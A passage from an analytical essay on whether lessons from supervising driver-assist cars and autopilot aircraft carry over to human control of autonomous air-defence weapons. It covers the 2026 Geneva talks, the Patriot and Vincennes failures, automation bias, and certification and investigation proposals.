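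Bode and Watts accept that limits matter but think the person's role at the moment of use is decisive, because earlier decisions can't anticipate everything. The growing use of slow attack drones supports their view. A drone flying at 50 metres per second is about as fast as a light aircraft, so a simple speed limit can't distinguish them. But if radar detects the drone 10 km away, the operator has up to 200 seconds, enough to check with air traffic control or look through a camera. Supervision can therefore help most against slow targets, where automatic limits are weakest, unless the drones arrive in large numbers.

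### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013. The convention restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds. The UN had aimed to conclude a binding agreement by 2026.

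On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference agreed to start developing rules, but not to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which they might later adopt as a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and that experts now have two years to draft a text.

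Campaigners were disappointed. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, called the decision "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. He may be right, since any member can block a text. But the decision gives the experts a drafting task and a deadline, and they will have to decide whether a person with a few seconds to stop an attack counts as controlling it.

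## How far lessons from cars and aircraft carry over to weapons

The experts drafting the Geneva text can draw on far more evidence about supervised cars and aircraft than about supervised weapons. How much of that evidence they can use depends on how similar the three supervising jobs are. The table compares a Level 2 car, an airliner on autopilot, and an on-the-loop weapon that defends a ship or base from air attack.

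| | Level 2 car | Airliner on autopilot | On-the-loop air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | One driver, usually with no special training | Two pilots, trained and retested on the aircraft type | Military crew trained on the system |
| Check on attention | Hand and gaze sensors | The other pilot | Other crew members |
| Time to intervene | Often 1 to 3 seconds | Seconds near the ground, often minutes in cruise | Under 4 seconds to about a minute for missiles, a few minutes for slow drones |
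| How the supervisor learns of a fault | View of the road, alerts | Instruments, alerts, the other pilot | Symbols on a screen, radio reports |
| Safe state after a stop | Stopped car | Stable flight by hand | Ceased fire, perhaps during an attack |
| Who certifies | Approval authority in Europe, manufacturer in the US | Aviation authority | Usually the armed forces that will use it |
| Who investigates failures | Usually police, sometimes a safety agency | Independent accident investigators | Usually the armed forces |

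Weapon crews resemble pilots more than drivers in their training and teamwork, so the lapses of untrained drivers are weaker evidence of how these crews will behave. But unlike airline pilots, who land aircraft routinely, an air defence crew may never face a real attack.

### When stopping is dangerous

A driver who brakes for a hazard that isn't there usually loses only a few seconds. An operator who wrongly stops an air defence system may let a missile through, so the operator needs to be much surer before stepping in. If the aim is to lose as few lives as possible, the operator should stop a shot only when

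*chance that the target is harmless > M ÷ (M + F)*

where M is the expected number of deaths if a real missile gets through, and F is the number if the shot hits a harmless aircraft. Suppose M is 20. For a friendly jet with a crew of two, the operator should stop the shot only if the chance of a mistake exceeds 91%. For an airliner with 200 people on board, the threshold is 9%. By the same reasoning, if needless braking does a thousandth as much harm as a crash, a driver should brake once the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.1%.

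The formula gives all lives equal weight, whereas the laws of war protect civilians more than soldiers, and no operator could work it out in 17 seconds. But it does show that "if in doubt, step in", which is good advice for drivers, can be bad advice for weapon operators. A second layer of defence on the ship could help. If it cuts M from 20 to 2, the threshold for the friendly jet falls from 91% to 50%, so the operator can step in when in doubt.

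In one of its deadliest failures, the Patriot air-defence system did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. The Patriot's clock had drifted by about a third of a second over 100 hours of continuous running. A Scud covers more than 500 metres in that time, so the system looked for it in the wrong place. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, specialists knew about the flaw and had written a fix. They gave the fix low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

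When a Scud missile hit Dhahran in 1991, the Patriot crew's power to veto a shot was useless because the system never proposed one, whereas a driver whose car misses an obstacle can still see it and brake. The Patriot specialists' mistake resembles Boeing's with MCAS, the automatic trim system on the 737 MAX, because both relied on untested assumptions about users. The specialists assumed that crews would not run the system long enough for its timing error to matter, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter a faulty activation.

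### The same human limits

The best argument for applying evidence from cars and aircraft to weapons is that the supervisors have the same kind of brain. After the Patriot shootdowns, an American general described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the aircraft maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense (2017) that when designers don't know how to solve a problem, they hand control back to a person, even if that person may have no chance of success.

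In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) applies research on cars to weapons. Some of that research identifies a danger zone between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they think the car is doing more than it is. Puscas infers that weapon operators need to know exactly which functions the machine is handling, and that a good display can't make up for poor training. Puscas also argues that it is unreasonable to expect operators to stay constantly vigilant.

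Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, applies lessons from weapons to cars. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises her argument that companies supervising robotaxis remotely are repeating the early mistakes of military drone programmes. In one case, drone operators shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. In another, a remote assistant told a Waymo robotaxi to turn left because the video showed a yellow light, but the light had already turned red. Both kinds of supervisor get bored when little happens and can be overwhelmed in an emergency. These are anecdotes, but the two groups have such different training and goals that their similar mistakes probably come from the job itself.

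In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings also described an experiment in which people drove a simulator for four hours. On average, their brain activity fell after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving themselves. The result suggests that keeping weapon operators busy may not be enough to keep them alert, although lower brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse driving.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares cars, aircraft and weapons, using Tesla, Airbus and Boeing, and the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems as examples. Patriot and Aegis have nearly the same modes, from manual identification to automatic firing, but the US Army used Patriot very differently from how the Navy used Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the Patriot's default, and critics said that the training relied on rote drills. The Navy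 assigned several sailors to identify each radar track and taught them that the equipment might fail.

Both approaches led to disaster. Kahn and colleagues argue that Patriot crews trusted the machine too much and the *Vincennes* crew too little. They conclude that an organisation's rules and training shape how far people trust a system, and that keeping a human involved can't prevent every accident. Their evidence can't show which approach is safer, because they compare only a few accidents, and the two systems faced different threats and traffic.

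Puscas draws the opposite lesson from the *Vincennes*, blaming a confusing display and too much trust in Aegis. The ship's records support Kahn and colleagues on trust, because Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing. A confusing display may well have contributed, though. Puscas also says that Patriot operators had 10 seconds to veto a shot, but the British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. With so few accidents to learn from, disagreements like these can change the lesson considerably.

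### An enemy who looks for weaknesses

Paul Scharre warned in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* that autonomous systems can be "brittle", working well in predictable conditions but failing badly in others. He imagined self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90%, although a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remained. Many people would accept that tradeoff for cars, but it is worse for weapons because an enemy will try to make the rare failures common.

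Aviation safety targets, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, mostly rest on the assumption that failures happen by chance, so they offer little reassurance about failures that someone causes on purpose. For example, a weapon system might mistake one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile because it misreads a certain combination of speed and descent. That combination is rare in ordinary traffic, but an enemy who discovers it could use a decoy to produce it on every flight, perhaps to make the defenders waste their missiles.

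An enemy can also attack the supervisor's ability to stop the weapon. Defense One notes that Patriot crews could physically disable their system in 2003, whereas stopping a distant weapon requires a working radio link and software that still responds to commands. Some drones fly to a safe area or land when they lose contact. But making a weapon stop firing whenever it loses contact gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, while letting it keep firing leaves it unsupervised.

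Even with a working link, a person may not be able to stop an attack. Many missiles can't be recalled after launch, whereas a driver can always brake. In a 2021 summary, which Puscas reprints, the chair of the UN expert group wrote that requiring a way to deactivate a weapon may go beyond what states require of weapons already in service.

Scharre worries most that many identical weapons will fail at the same time. He compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost 10% off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading after a sudden fall. Scharre proposes "human circuit breakers" for weapons, but the stock market's breakers work automatically because people are too slow. A closer equivalent would be a weapon that pauses after a set number of shots until someone approves more, although the pause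 could be fatal during a mass attack.

### Human targets and too few tests

Road and aviation regulators judge safety by how rarely people get hurt. Many weapons are meant to hurt people, so their supervisors also have to judge whether the harm is lawful. A driver can usually see whether a lane is clear, but an operator watching a soldier on a screen may have to decide whether that soldier is trying to surrender. Evidence from cars and aircraft applies best to missile defences, where the supervisor mainly has to catch identification errors, and least to weapons that attack people.

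Realistic trials are also scarce. In 2003, the Patriot succeeded in nine out of nine attempts against ballistic missiles. Even if those attempts were typical of future attacks, they would show with 95% confidence only that its success rate was above about 72% (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Tesla, by contrast, can count collisions over billions of miles, though its comparisons have other problems.

Armed forces could test for false alarms more easily. A battery could watch ordinary air traffic for months in automatic mode with its launchers disconnected, recording every aircraft it would have fired at. This would give many thousands of trials, but it wouldn't reproduce jamming, damaged aircraft or an enemy's tricks. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, then an analyst for the US Joint Staff, acknowledged that it was becoming harder to predict how such systems would perform against an enemy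 that adapts.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, warns against relying on simulation alone for weapons, because real driving has exposed hidden failures in self-driving cars. She wants governments to build physical test ranges and develop shared test methods. The methods may be easier to share than the results, because an enemy could use the results to find where to attack.

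### Certifying the weapon instead of watching it

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings argues that certification matters more than "meaningful human control", a phrase she considers too vague. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and stress makes mistakes more likely. She cites a 1994 accident in which American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. One investigation found 130 human errors. Because humans were fully in control, their record is the right standard for judging a machine.

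Her alternative is for people to decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions, and the weapon must be shown to identify those targets better than a person could. In her view, a Tomahawk missile meets this standard for a well-mapped building, though people can still choose the wrong building, as they did when the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. She wrote that machine vision was too unreliable for moving targets, and that engineers didn't know how to certify it for cars or weapons. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but using it in a weapon still requires evidence that the weapon works in war.

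Cummings has since become stricter about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) calls for a ban on using the technology to control weapons until researchers can predict its hallucinations (confident but false outputs). She still prefers strict testing to an outright ban for AI in weapons generally.

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, such as a stop button, from indirect control through design and testing, and argue that both matter. They found that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required both, but let officials waive almost every requirement except the legal review in cases of "urgent military operational need". The 2023 version still lets officials waive its senior-level review in urgent cases.

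They also found no specific guidance on how an operator should override a weapon, though classified rules may contain some. Aviation's rule for abandoning an unstable approach is a useful model because pilots don't have to invent a standard under pressure. A weapon crew could have a similar rule, such as holding fire on any track in a civil air corridor unless a second sensor confirms that it is a missile. Asiana 214's crew broke the approach rule, so a rule for weapons would also need practice and enforcement.

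Firlej and Taeihagh compared weapons with cars at Levels 3 to 5, not Level 2. They found that federal guidance no longer assumed that such cars needed a human driver, while weapons policy still required human judgment. The difference makes sense because safer driving without a human largely answers the main objection to such cars, but better accuracy in a weapon doesn't settle who should decide to kill.

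Hall describes and praises the safety and legal reviews that the US military carries out on its own weapons. But an armed force that urgently wants a weapon has a reason to approve it, and the same conflict of interest is why airlines don't certify their own aircraft. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI calls for certification before the military awards a contract, because the design largely determines whether anyone can supervise the weapon later. Cummings would also end American weapon makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents, a kind of protection Tesla did not have in *Benavides*.

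### What each civil safeguard would need

**Limits on where and when a weapon may fire** carry over most easily because they don't depend on an alert operator. However, the weapon must be able to determine its position even when an enemy is jamming satellite navigation. Designers also have to decide whether crews can override the limits. Kahn and colleagues contrast Airbus, whose flight controls normally stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing, whose pilots can exceed them. Both makers have good safety records. For weapons, a sensible compromise would be to require two people to change a limit and to record who did it.

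An enemy who learns the limits on a weapon's automatic fire can exploit them. If a ship's gun fires automatically only at objects faster than 250 metres per second, an enemy could choose a slower missile, such as the American Harpoon, which flies at about 240 metres per second. The gun should be able to fire at slower objects with an operator's approval, and the exact limits should be disclosed to inspectors but not to the public.

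**Operator monitoring** for weapons would need to trigger a different response to inattention from the one used in cars. A car can eventually stop if its driver falls asleep, but a weapon that stops may leave a ship undefended. It would be better to alert a second operator, much as Uber's improved monitoring sent reports to a supervisor. Puscas says that military use of eye movements and other body signals to monitor operators is still largely exploratory. The sensors would also have to show more than where someone is looking, since an operator can stare at a mislabelled symbol without questioning it.

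Validating response times would require testing ordinary crews who don't know when a false target will appear, with the usual noise, alerts and fatigue. The test system must not be able to fire, and another unit should guard against any real threat. The results should report the slowest crews' times as well as the average. Armed forces should publish whether a weapon passes such a test, even if they keep the times secret.

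Independent investigation would need a recorder that stores what the system detected, what the crew saw and what each did. An essay for the Hoover Institution recommends using logs, as aviation does, to trace a failure to the user, the training or the technology. The investigators would need security clearance and independence from the commanders involved. They may still be unable to reach a battlefield or interview witnesses on the other side. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown wasn't independent of the military, but its public summary identified the faulty classification criteria, so armed forces can disclose useful lessons without publishing everything.
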